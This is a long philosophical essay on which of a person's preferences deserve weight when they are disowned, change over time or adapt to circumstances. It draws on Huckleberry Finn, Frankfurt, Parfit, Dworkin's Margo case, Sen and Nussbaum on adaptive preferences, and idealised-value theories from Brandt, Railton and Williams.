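In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing this is stealing. His conscience tells him he is wronging Jim's owner, who never did him any harm, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. But when two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck can't bring himself to tell the truth and says the man is white. He then condemns himself as too weak to do right.

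The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made this episode famous in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), describing it as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality, in which sympathy fortunately won. Bennett compared Huck with the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler, who seems to have felt some natural revulsion at mass murder and was proud of overcoming it. If people's considered principles always had authority over the feelings they disown, Himmler would have been right to suppress his revulsion and Huck wrong to give in to his sympathy.

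Bennett thought of Huck's sympathy as a feeling, not as a response to reasons. Nomy Arpaly disagrees. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), she argues that during their time together on the raft, Huck has come to see that Jim is a person like himself, though he never puts this into words. His reluctance to betray Jim is a response to this fact, so he acts for a good reason without recognising it as one. Arpaly also gives the example of a student who believes she should finish her doctorate in chemistry but grows restless and miserable, and eventually leaves. She thinks she is giving in to a whim, but her restlessness is a response to signs that the subject doesn't suit her, which she has never added up.

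Arpaly's account explains why it isn't just luck that Huck does the right thing, but it doesn't imply that people should generally trust their feelings over their judgement. A parent who can't bear to hold a crying child still for an injection is also moved by sympathy, and the child may be worse off as a result.

Huck's case is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that disowning a want always deprives it of authority. Watson could try to answer that Huck's conscience is only the product of his upbringing, like an aversion to divorce that persists in someone who sees no justification for staying married. Watson says that this aversion isn't one of the person's values. But Huck believes what he was taught and would defend it in a calm moment, so by Watson's test it is one of his values.

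However, the case doesn't show that Huck's want itself gives him a reason to act. Jim's claim to freedom would give Huck a reason to help him even if Huck felt no sympathy. Harmless desires provide a better test, because the people who have them are usually the ones who would benefit from satisfying them. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil. This man sees no reason to act on them and thinks he loses nothing by abstaining. If his belief about the devil is false, he may be giving up pleasure and love for no good reason.

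Frankfurt's theory can't explain what has gone wrong here. He stated that a second-order volition may be capricious and may be based on anything. The unwilling addict and the man who fears the devil could therefore have desires with exactly the same structure. They differ because the addict has good grounds for rejecting his craving.

### Wentworth's feeling of yumminess

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, holds that a disowned want still counts. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, a November 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, he argued that people find out what they value by imagining things and noticing which ones arouse a feeling of yearning, which he calls "yumminess". His own examples include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of how minds work. He contrasts these values with Goodness, his term for whatever messages people spread about what others should value.

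According to Wentworth, people mostly can't choose what they yearn for. When a society condemns attraction between men, a gay man's attraction doesn't go away, but he may come to feel ashamed or lonely. Wentworth describes such people as tying themselves in knots. He thinks they should pay attention to what they actually value and discard much of what others have told them to value.

Wentworth doesn't recommend acting on every impulse. He imagines a man called Albert who discards all conventional morality, does whatever appeals to him at the moment, and ends up friendless, broke or in prison. Many social rules help people get what they want in the long run, so Wentworth advises checking whether a rule is useful before discarding it.

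One commenter objected that this view gives no way to distinguish the gay man from a heroin addict. Suppose the thought of heroin makes the addict yearn for it more than for anything else, and everyone around him disapproves of the drug. On this view, heroin is then among his values, and his wish to stop looks like mere social pressure. The commenter thought that both men might say they want not to want what they want, but that the addict is right and the gay man is mistaken.

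Wentworth replied to a similar question that drugs can overwrite a person's values. People have reason to avoid this beforehand, but once it has happened, he sees no particular reason, from the person's own point of view, to undo it. This may be true of the willing addict, but it is plainly false of the unwilling one, who is desperate to undo it.

The commenter's explanation doesn't say what makes one man right about what he wants to want and the other wrong. The difference probably lies in their reasons. The addict can point to his ruined health and neglected children, which would be just as bad if nobody disapproved of heroin. If the gay man lived among people who saw nothing wrong with his attraction, he would have little reason to reject it. This doesn't settle every case, because some people reject their desires for religious reasons that don't depend on anyone's disapproval. Whether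 they are mistaken depends partly on whether their religion is true.

Other commenters questioned the division between what people yearn for and what others have taught them. Steven Byrnes described a 12-year-old girl who loves a style of dress because older girls wear it. Wentworth agreed that the style is among her values if it appeals to her directly, but not if she only wants to be liked. So the origin of a desire doesn't matter to him, and a religious ideal that someone has come to love could be as much their own as any appetite.

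Another commenter thinks it important to help sick friends, but finds the prospect of buying and delivering their groceries merely annoying. In another example, Alex has the reverse problem. He learned in childhood that a certain kind of behaviour kept him safe. He now knows the lesson no longer applies and would like to unlearn it, but the behaviour still strongly appeals to him. It would be odd to say that the behaviour is one of Alex's values and that helping sick friends isn't one of the commenter's.

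These objections suggest that yearning is better treated as evidence of what someone values, which is roughly how one critic of the post regarded it. It is useful evidence when people's stated principles come from fear or shame, but poor evidence when a drug or an old habit produces the yearning. Wentworth says that people often misjudge their own values, so he could accept much of this. But he would have to give up the idea that a wish to be rid of a yearning counts only if it arouses a yearning of its own.

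### How often people resist what they want

Addicts and runaways are unusual, but less dramatic conflicts are common. For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), the psychologist Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues gave smartphones to 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg. For a week, the phones prompted them several times a day to report whether they were feeling a desire or had just felt one, how strong it was, whether it conflicted with their other goals, and whether they had tried to resist it. They reported 7,827 desires.

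About 47% of these desires conflicted at least to some extent with another goal, and people tried to resist about 42%. They acted on roughly 70% of the desires they didn't resist and 17% of those they did. People therefore acted on about 7% of all the desires (17% of 42%) despite trying to resist them. In a companion paper based on the same data, the researchers reported that resistance failed most often with desires to use media and to work.

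These figures don't measure how many of the desires people disowned. Someone who wants a nap but has a report to finish may resist the nap without wishing she weren't sleepy. Even the 7% probably includes many desires that people would have been glad to satisfy at another time. People can also disown a want without resisting it, if they have given up trying. The study shows that wants often conflict with people's other aims, and that people's actions are an unreliable guide to what they were trying to do, particularly when they pick up their phones.

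### Wishing that everyone would stop

People can also regret using something without disowning their desire for it. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues investigated this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), using experiments with more than a thousand American college students. The researchers first asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked how the students would value having all participants at their university, themselves included, deactivate their accounts. The students had an incentive to answer honestly because the researchers might carry out their choices.

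On average, users wanted $59 to quit TikTok by themselves and $47 to quit Instagram by themselves. But they would pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, quit TikTok, and $10 for the same on Instagram. The researchers estimated that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users would be better off, by their own valuations, if the platform didn't exist.

These students' answers don't show that most of them are unwilling addicts, because someone could give the same answers without any inner conflict. When the people in the front rows at a concert stand up, those behind must stand to see the stage. Each of them may prefer that everybody sit down, and also want to stand as long as others are standing, without wishing to be free of that desire. Similarly, a student may use TikTok because her friends talk about what they have seen there, and may consider this a good reason.

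The two problems need different remedies. An unwilling addict would welcome a device that removed his craving, even if nobody else had one. A student caught in a collective trap would be worse off if someone closed only her account, since the average user would want $59 to accept this. She needs an arrangement that applies to everyone at once. Some students may have both problems, but the experiment measured what they would pay for, so it can't show whether they wished they wanted the platforms less.

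### Nora at midnight

Whether Nora disowns her desire therefore depends on what she wishes for. Suppose she could take a harmless pill that would remove her desire to open the feed at night, while her friends went on watching. If she would take it, she disowns the desire. If she would refuse it because she would miss out on their jokes, but would be delighted if they all stopped at eleven, her friend does her no favour by hiding her phone.

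Suppose she would take the pill because she is tired every morning and can hardly remember what she watched. These are good reasons, and they would be just as good if nobody disapproved of the feed. Her want then gives her very little reason to open the feed. She may be restless without it for fifteen minutes, which is a reason to relieve the restlessness, but she could do that by reading even a dull book.

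Nora's want can still have some claim, unlike the mother's impulse. She finds some of the videos funny and objects only to losing sleep over them. On the night before a holiday, when she can sleep late, she may watch for an hour and have no regrets. If the want had no claim even then, she would have to count that hour as a lapse, and she has no reason to.

Her friend can also decide more easily what to do when she asks for the phone back. If she still wishes at midnight that she didn't want the feed, her request comes from the desire she asked him to help her resist, and he can reasonably remind her of this before returning the phone. If she says that her sister is ill and may be trying to call, she has a new reason, and he should give her the phone at once.

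But suppose Nora sleeps well and enjoys half an hour of videos before bed, and her only reason for wishing she didn't want them is that her grandmother taught her idle amusement is wicked. Here there is more to be said for her want than for her wish to be rid of it. A system trained on what people click would record the same tap in both cases. A friend could ask her why she feels guilty and tell her he sees no harm in the videos, but he would still be wrong to slip the phone back into her bag after she had asked him to keep it.

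## When a person changes, do the old preferences or the new ones count?

Nora has her desire for the feed and her wish to be rid of it on the same night, so a friend can ask her about both. But at 25 she wanted a priest at her funeral, and at 60 she wants no religious service. If a preference counts because someone holds it, it is unclear whether it still counts once that person has given it up.

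### Wanting to be a poet

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, began by setting aside desires that are conditional on their own persistence. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises usually wants this only if she still feels like swimming then, so if the desire has gone, she has no reason to swim. Many desires for enjoyment are like this, because people enjoy getting the thing only while they want it. Other desires have no such condition. A man who campaigns to save Venice wants the city to survive even if he later stops caring about it.

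Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if they did, so his desire wasn't conditional on his continuing to have it. The desire later faded, although he never came to think poetry less worthwhile. He asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems, though he no longer wanted to, and he expected most people to find it hard to believe that it did.

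He used the example against a common view of prudence, on which people have most reason to do whatever will best fulfil all their desires over their whole lives. Defenders of this view often say that it makes no difference when a person has a desire, so a young man should save for an old age he hardly thinks about. But the Venice campaigner might lose interest after fifty years, with five years left to live. If we multiply each desire's strength by the years it lasts, his old desire, with a strength of 8, scores 400, while a new passion with a strength of 10 scores only 50. He would then have to keep paying into the Venice fund, though he will never again want to. Defenders of the view could say that past desires don't count because they are past, but that would be admitting that timing matters. They would then have to explain why he should care about desires he will have later, since he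 doesn't have those now either.

One explanation is that future desires will eventually be present. The young man will one day be old and want the money, whereas the poet's old desire has gone for good. This is reasonable, but it doesn't help with future desires that a person now despises. Parfit borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a young man who values sex, spontaneity and frequent risks expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he sees the difference as only a matter of taste, prudence may require him to protect his chances of a respectable middle age, perhaps by not signing radical petitions. But if he thinks his future values are worthless, he can't rationally give them the same weight as values he thinks are justified.

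Parfit therefore distinguished between losing a desire and changing one's mind about what is worth desiring. When people change their minds, they can usually ignore the old desire, because it depended on a judgement they now reject. He made an exception for changes that people regard as corruption. He noted that many poets make worse and worse selections from their own work in successive editions. A poet who knows this about himself has reason to trust his earlier choices. So whether the person's judgement improved matters more than which preference came later.

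### The sceptic who asks for a priest

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt imagined a case that is almost the reverse of Nora's. A man who has rebelled against his religious upbringing insists for most of his life that nobody should call a priest when he is dying. On his deathbed he weakens and asks for one. Anyone trying to satisfy his desires as fully as possible must weigh the wish he held firmly for many years against the one he formed in fear as he was dying. Brandt thought there was no satisfactory way to do this. People's desires appear, fade and contradict one another, and he doubted that the idea of maximising their satisfaction over a lifetime was intelligible.

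Part of the difficulty is deciding how much a desire's duration should count. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* treats this as separate from comparing the strength of desires. Parfit found it plausible that a desire that is someone's strongest for fifty years counts for more than one that is their strongest for five minutes, but he thought the answer was unclear for weak desires. The sceptic's family should send the priest away if duration counts for a lot, but let him in if only present strength counts.

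The philosopher Krister Bykvist has replied that preference theories need not satisfy outdated desires, and can exclude them for some reason other than their being past. One such rule would count a desire only if the person has it at the time it concerns. This excludes both yesterday's and tomorrow's desires about today, so it treats all times alike. Some philosophers, such as H. E. Baber, count past desires that weren't conditional on lasting, but the University of Oxford's *Past Desires and Well-being*, a summary of a talk, argues that desire theorists have to reject this view.

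Under the rule just described, the sceptic should have his priest, because he will want the priest when the priest is there. The rule doesn't settle which of Nora's two wishes to follow, since she will be dead at her funeral, but Parfit's distinction does. Nora gave up her first wish because she rejected the belief behind it, but she will lose the second only by dying, which isn't a change of mind. If her family want to honour her wishes, they have a good reason to follow the second. The sceptic's family have a harder task, because they can't easily tell whether he has come to believe or is only afraid. But they might reasonably call the priest in either case, since he is frightened and a priest may comfort him.

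Sometimes a decision itself changes what the person wants. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. Bykvist argues that she should compare how she would feel about being married while married with how she would feel about being single while single, and ignore how she would feel about the life she doesn't lead. If she would loathe her marriage but would be fairly happy on her own, though a little wistful, she should stay single. This is sensible advice for someone with no settled view about marriage. It is less convincing for someone who has strong convictions now and expects to lose them, because it counts those convictions only to the extent that they affect how she will feel later.

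### Weighing a person's different selves

For more than ten years, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew struggled to decide whether to adopt a child. He valued time with his friends and knew he would have less of it as a parent. But he had also watched friends become parents and start to care more about time with their children. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that people facing such decisions should take account of what they valued in the past, what they value now and what they will value later. He calls the person at each time a "self". The value of an option is the weighted sum of each self's valuation:

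value of an option = (past weight × past valuation) + (present weight × present valuation) + (future weight × future valuation)

The weights add up to 1. For someone whose values never change, the result is the same as in ordinary decision theory.

An example from Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, shows how much depends on the weights. Paul can go to art school and become a struggling artist, or go to business school, acquire a banker's values and become a successful banker. Suppose, leaving his past aside, that art school would not change his values. Voorhoeve gives the best life Paul can imagine a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0, and uses gambles to place other lives between them. If Paul would be indifferent between life as a struggling artist and a gamble with an 80% chance of the best life and a 20% chance of the worst, the artist's life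 has a value of 0.8. Paul now gives life as a banker only 0.3, but he would give it 1 once he was a banker.

| Option | Present Paul | Future Paul | Equal weights | Present 0.2, future 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art school | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Business school | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

With equal weights, Paul should go to art school. If his future self gets four-fifths of the weight, he should go to business school. The answer changes when his future self's weight passes five-sevenths, or about 71%. The calculation assumes that the best life means as much to the banker as to the artist. If bankers cared less about everything, a banker's 1 might be worth no more than an artist's 0.7.

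It is hard to say what could determine how much weight each self gets. One could weight every self equally, or favour selves who held their values for longer or whose values are closer to the person's present ones. *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post, compares a person to a collective in which each self holds power for a time and then passes it on. The present self may be permitted to favour its own values a little, but it has to consider those who will live with its decisions, and it may owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for it. These considerations are reasonable, but they don't settle the exact weights. If Paul sets the weights himself, he can make art school come out ahead by giving his present self most of the weight, and a future Paul could do the same for business school.

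Voorhoeve is more pessimistic. He argues that judging Paul's welfare by his present preferences ignores how he will see his life as a banker, while judging it by his future preferences ignores his present interest in what kind of person he becomes. Voorhoeve suggests that questions of justice may call for a different standard, based on goods that people with different ideas of a good life can all recognise. That standard might help a government decide whether Paul needs support, but it probably wouldn't help Paul choose a school, since he could do well by it in either career.

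Weighted sums also give odd results for Nora's funeral. Suppose that at 25 she valued a religious funeral at 9 and a secular one at 3, while at 60 she values them at 2 and 7. With equal weights, the religious funeral wins by 5.5 to 5, because the younger Nora cared more about the difference. If the younger Nora has only a fifth of the weight, the secular funeral wins by 6.2 to 3.4. But neither calculation reflects why Nora changed her mind. She wanted a priest because she believed his prayers would help her soul. If they can't, a religious funeral won't give the younger Nora what she was hoping for. If they can, the older Nora needs the prayers just as much, whatever she now thinks. Both points hold however much weight her younger self deserves. Perhaps the older Nora is comfortable only because the younger one worked hard and saved, but it's hard to see why she should have a religious funeral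 in return.

### Margo's instructions

Nora can explain why she changed her mind, but people with dementia may lose their old preferences without being able to reject them. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the American philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real patient with Alzheimer's disease, whom a medical student named Andrew Firlik had described under the name Margo. She enjoyed painting, music and peanut-butter sandwiches, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked readers to suppose that, before she became ill, Margo had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she developed Alzheimer's. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

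Dworkin argued that Margo's doctors should follow her instructions. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good as a whole. Someone may care how her life ends in the way an author cares how a book ends. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so on Dworkin's account she can't revoke her earlier one. Her doctors would respect her autonomy by acting on the last decision she was able to make about her life as a whole.

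The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She pointed out that people who sign such documents may know little about dementia and can't reconsider once they learn what it is like. Many people also take life as it comes and have no overall plan to protect. She argued that doctors should pay attention to the patient in front of them, who is enjoying herself and would lose a great deal by dying. She also questioned whether the woman who signed the document and the woman with dementia are the same person in the way Dworkin's argument requires. If they aren't, one person has refused treatment on another's behalf.

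Dworkin's case is strongest when he denies that Margo has repudiated anything. She enjoys her sandwiches, but she hasn't judged that her earlier values were mistaken. This doesn't show that her doctors should let her die, though. The antibiotics may be good for her because she enjoys her life, whatever she now believes or once believed. Her instructions would have much more force if she were in constant pain, or if the treatment would frighten her, because her present interests would then count against the treatment too.

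Agnieszka Jaworska questioned the dispute's assumptions in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that some patients can still value things after they have lost much of their memory and can no longer see their lives as a whole. A patient may treat something as important, not just pleasant, without being able to plan how to achieve it. If Margo values her painting in this sense, she has more than the bare pleasures Dworkin attributed to her, and her doctors have a reason to attend to her present values as well as her old ones.

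### Predicting change

Dresser's worry about poor information applies to healthy people too. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some how much their personalities, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected to change over the next ten. They compared, for example, the changes 30-year-olds expected with the changes 40-year-olds remembered. Older people, like younger ones, expected to change less than people ten years older remembered changing, although both expected and remembered changes tended to shrink with age.

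The researchers also found that people seemed willing to pay for this mistake. On average, people said they would pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others said they would pay only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago perform now.

Critics have suggested that people may exaggerate how much they changed in the past, rather than underestimate how much they will change in the future. The researchers anticipated this objection. For personality, they compared people's answers with a survey that had tested the same adults twice, about ten years apart, and concluded that the predictions were too low. But people often answer the same questions slightly differently on different days, so comparing two tests can exaggerate how much they changed. The researchers had no such check for values or preferences. The concert prices are also weak evidence, because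 a band that was popular ten years ago may now be past its best. In 2022, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura reported that the gap between past and expected change was larger among Americans than among Japanese, so the original figures may not apply everywhere.

Even so, the study is a good reason for caution about binding decisions. A healthy 50-year-old who writes instructions for her eighties may be wrongly sure that she will always hate depending on others. She would do well to review the instructions every few years. That wouldn't have helped Margo after she became ill, but it would have made her instructions better evidence of what she cared about.

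### Being glad later

People who foresee a change in their preferences sometimes take it as a reason to make the choice that would cause it. They think that if they will be glad they did something, they should do it. In a 2009 article, the philosopher Elizabeth Harman argued that this can be bad reasoning even when the prediction is correct and the later gladness is reasonable. One of her examples concerns the parents of a deaf baby, who are deciding whether to have the deafness treated. If they refuse, they may well be glad later, because they will love the deaf adult their child has become, whose friendships and achievements may be closely tied to being deaf. Their gladness would be reasonable, but it wouldn't show that refusing treatment was the better choice, because if they had accepted it, they might have been equally glad to know the adult who resulted.

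Pettigrew gives a starker example, similar to another of Harman's. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer around age forty. If she waits three months, she will have a different child, who won't face that risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will come to love that child and be glad she didn't wait. Yet it seems clear that she should wait.

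Her future gladness is a poor guide because it would come from an attachment that doesn't exist yet and that her choice would create. She can learn from it what loving this child would be like, but not whether to conceive now. Expected gladness is more useful to a man who dreads the dentist but may expect to be glad he went, because the treatment will save a tooth. Saving the tooth is a good reason to go, and he already has it. On Harman's argument, then, people can still consider what they will think later, but they need to ask what they would be glad about and whether it counts in favour of the choice now.

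Giving future selves very heavy weights will favour choices that lead people to approve of having made them, including some that are plainly bad. Suppose Deborah now values conceiving at once at 2 and waiting at 9. If she conceives at once, she will later value having done so at 10, whereas if she waits, she will later value that at 9. With nine-tenths of the weight on her future self, conceiving at once scores 9.2 and waiting scores 9.

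### Changing people to fit the world

Deborah's preferences would change as a side effect of having a child, but people might also change their preferences so that more of them are satisfied. In *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006), the philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would do this. He supposed that he was married to Sam, had close friends, and was devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would remove all these attachments. Afterwards he would want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would get plenty of each. Over his lifetime, he would satisfy more of his desires than without the pill.

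If satisfaction is all that matters, he should apparently take it. Rawls had likewise objected that theories that value only overall satisfaction would have people ready to give up any loyalty for a more satisfying one. Voorhoeve explains what such a person would be missing. Deep friendship involves enjoying a friend's company, helping her when she needs it, and being prepared to take steps to keep caring about her. Someone who would swap his friends for desires that are easier to satisfy has never been committed to them in this last way.

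According to *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz 2023), Brian Barry answered Rawls in 1989 by distinguishing the view that it is good for people to acquire satisfied desires from the view that it is good for them to get what they already want. On the second view, giving people new desires in order to satisfy them does them no good. Parfit imagines an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Someone injects you with it, and every morning for fifty years you strongly want another dose and immediately get one. The second view explains why it is hard to believe that this would make your life any better, even though it would give you more than 18,000 satisfied desires.

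Christoph Fehige developed a version of the second view in his contribution to *Preferences*, the collection he edited with Wessels. He imagined that we paint the tree nearest to Sydney Opera House red, then give a woman named Kate a pill that makes her want it to be red. He thought this would do her no favour. On his view, having a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference at all, while having a frustrated one is worse than either. A preference is in this way like a debt, since a person gains nothing by incurring a debt and repaying it, but once she has one, it is better to repay it. Fehige can therefore say that giving Kate the pill did her no good, but that if she had taken it before the tree was painted, painting the tree would have done her good.

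Dietz objects that this view is extremely pessimistic. It implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better for a person than never having been born, and that a wonderful life with one frustrated desire is worse. Fehige accepted these consequences, though few others would. It also seems good to introduce a friend to a hobby that she comes to love, even if it satisfies no desire she already had. Fehige would have to explain this benefit differently, for example by saying that the hobby relieves her boredom.

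Fehige's view also gives little reason to object to pills like Arneson's. If the pill erased all of Arneson's frustrated desires and left the satisfied ones, Fehige would find it hard to object unless desires that no longer exist still count as frustrated. But if they do, Parfit could ask whether he must write poems because he wanted to when he was young.

Dietz tries to avoid these problems by making benefits depend on who is choosing. When someone is deciding whether to give Kate a desire, its satisfaction doesn't count as a benefit to her from that person's point of view. It does count from the point of view of a bystander who can't prevent the desire but can satisfy it. This has plausible implications for what each of them should do. But it also means Kate's life may be going well from one point of view and badly from another, even when everyone agrees on all the facts about it. Dietz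 regards this as a serious drawback.

In *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2019), Dale Dorsey argues that preference theories needn't be neutral between getting what one wants and wanting what one gets, because what a person has reason to do is a separate question from what would make their life go best. Even if the pill would give Arneson a life with more satisfaction, his love for Sam and his devotion to philosophy give him reasons now to protect them. Dietz doubts that a theory of reasons alone avoids the drawbacks of the other proposals. But Dorsey's suggestion fits the way people think about their attachments. A husband who refused the pill would probably say that he loves Sam, and he needn't claim to have worked out which life would contain more satisfaction. The suggestion helps less once someone has taken the pill, because he no longer cares about Sam and his present attachments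 give him reasons to stay as he is.

Changing someone's preferences isn't always wrong. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, describes a teenager who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents do well to interest her in painting or sport. But Zinke also imagines a machine that deletes people's unsatisfied preferences and makes them want whatever is already the case. If the last dinosaur died on a Tuesday, for example, they would want that to be so. People might not want the machine to alter them, but it could change that preference first. Zinke suggests that we should satisfy people's existing preferences where we can, and change them only where we can't. But someone who values only satisfaction has no reason to adopt this rule, because the obvious reasons for it concern people's control over their own lives.

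The rule is also incomplete, because it doesn't say how we may change people. If the girl's parents take her to a painting class, she can decide for herself whether painting is worth her time, and she can keep singing if she likes. If they slip a pill into her breakfast, she can do neither. That difference matters to anyone who can shape what other people want, whether a parent, an advertiser or the designer of an AI system.

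### Sour grapes

People also adjust their preferences without anyone's help. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes concludes that they are sour. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster took the fable as his model in *Sour Grapes* (1983), where he asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have shrunk to fit what they can get. He distinguished this kind of change from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox's preference changes without its noticing, and it comes to believe something false about the grapes.

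The Indian economist Amartya Sen gave the problem its political importance. He argued that people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems realistic, so a survey of their desires would make their deprivation look minor. He cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, carried out the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one in forty widows, although the widows' health was probably no better. The survey recorded people's opinions of their own health, so it is only indirect evidence about their preferences, but someone who doesn't think she is ill is unlikely to ask for a doctor.

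In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described Vasanti, a woman from Ahmedabad in India who stayed for years with a husband who beat her. Vasanti disliked the abuse but thought women had to put up with such things. She eventually left him, and a women's organisation helped her with a loan and work. She then came to think she had been wronged. Nussbaum concluded that governments shouldn't rely on people's preferences alone, and proposed a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, such as being healthy and safe from violence.

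It would be wrong to dismiss every preference that people have fitted to their circumstances. In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objected to the assumption that disabled people who are happy with their bodies must have learned to accept something bad. A woman who has used a wheelchair since childhood may know exactly what she is missing and not want it. The fact that she would have had different preferences if she had been able to walk doesn't by itself show that she is mistaken, since other people's preferences also depend on the bodies they have.

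Vasanti's acceptance of her marriage is different because it rested partly on the belief that she had no alternative and partly on the belief that wives have no right to complain. When she found work and a place to live, she could see that the first belief was false, and she came to reject the second. Her new preference therefore deserves more weight than the old one, and it would even if she had lived with her husband for fifty years and without him for only a week. If she had left, missed her village and moved back there to live on her own, nobody would have had grounds to say that she was adapting to anything.

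## Can reflection show which preferences count?

Vasanti rejected her old preference only after leaving her husband and finding work. A friend who wanted to help her earlier would have needed another way to tell which of her preferences to act on. Many philosophers suggest asking what a person would prefer if she knew more and thought more clearly, even if she never does.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, states this idealising view as the claim that a thing is valuable in itself for a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it after a specified improvement. The attitudes might be desires, judgements or commitments, and the improvement might be learning all the relevant facts, imagining them vividly or resolving inconsistencies. The words "and because" distinguish this view from realism. A realist can agree that a fully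 informed person would value friendship, but thinks that such a person would be seeing that friendship is good, whereas the idealising view holds that friendship is good for the person because they would value it.

This lets subjectivists say that people can be wrong about what to value. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Betty is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she realised that she only wanted to impress her friend Beatrice. Denny is about to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, but if he vividly pictured the several lives the money could save, he would rather save them. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and keeps paying to swap one holiday for another. If she thought about what this was costing her, she would rank the cities consistently.

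### Brandt, Railton and Williams

Philosophers disagree about what the improvement should be. Richard Brandt, who described the dying sceptic, called his version "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible, at moments when they bear on the desire. Nobody may praise, scold or persuade her. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment or result from it. Someone whose parents taught her to look down on manual work might lose her aversion after repeatedly picturing a carpenter's day. Brandt liked the test because it relies only on facts and their psychological effects, without assuming that anything is worth wanting. But he accepted that some desires acquired early in life might survive any number of repetitions, and his test counts those as rational too.

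Peter Railton saw that a person may need something he would not want if he were fully informed. A lost hiker has good reason to want a map, but he would have no use for one if he knew everything about the area. In 1986 Railton therefore proposed asking what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to want, if he were about to take that person's place. His example was Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

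Bernard Williams required less. He asked what sound deliberation could lead a person to do, given their existing motives and once any false beliefs were corrected. Deliberation could include finding means to an end, fitting several projects together, or imagining what an option would be like. Lonnie wants to feel better, so he has a reason to drink water. Williams contrasted such cases with a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army. Owen hates everything about military life and has no motive that joining would serve. On Williams's view, Owen's family can't truthfully say he has a reason to join, however strongly they feel about it.

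The proposals may have different implications even for Lonnie's craving for milk. He might go on craving it however often he rehearsed the facts, and Brandt's test would then count the craving as rational, though Lonnie might have a stronger rational desire to recover. Railton's informed adviser would want him to stop wanting milk. In the summary of a talk, Dorsey argues that both critics and defenders of idealising have overlooked how different its roles in a subjectivist theory can be. Brandt used it to test desires, Railton to produce advice, and Williams to find out what a person's existing motives support.

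### Why improve anyone's attitudes?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why subjectivists should want to improve people's attitudes. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, sets out Enoch's argument and replies to it. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in your watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch could never be wrong, even with a flat battery. Subjectivists say that our attitudes make things valuable, so they seem to have no reason to prefer an improved attitude to an ordinary one.

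Enoch thought this left them with a dilemma. If they rely on people's actual desires, they get implausible results, since people often want things that would do them no good. If they rely on improved desires, they get better results but appear to be adjusting the theory to fit answers they already accept on other grounds. He made an exception for subjectivists who think the ordinary idea of value is confused and propose to replace it. Sobel points out that many defenders of idealising have presented their theories this way, so the exception applies to many of them.

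Sobel's main reply is that improved desires do have an independent truth to track, but it concerns what the options are like, not how good they are. He compares idealising to a careful test to find someone's favourite ice cream. The testers might rinse the taster's mouth between samples, make sure he is equally hungry for each, and vary the order in case he can still taste his toothpaste during the first. They don't need to know which flavour he will like, or to believe that one flavour is really the best. Similarly, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get.

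He adds that anyone trying to rig a theory would hardly choose this one, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. That is fair, and the ice-cream case shows that a procedure can improve our knowledge of someone's preferences without assuming what those preferences ought to be. But the taster presumably already wanted a flavour he would enjoy. Although the test helps him find one, it doesn't show that information should also decide what he wants for its own sake.

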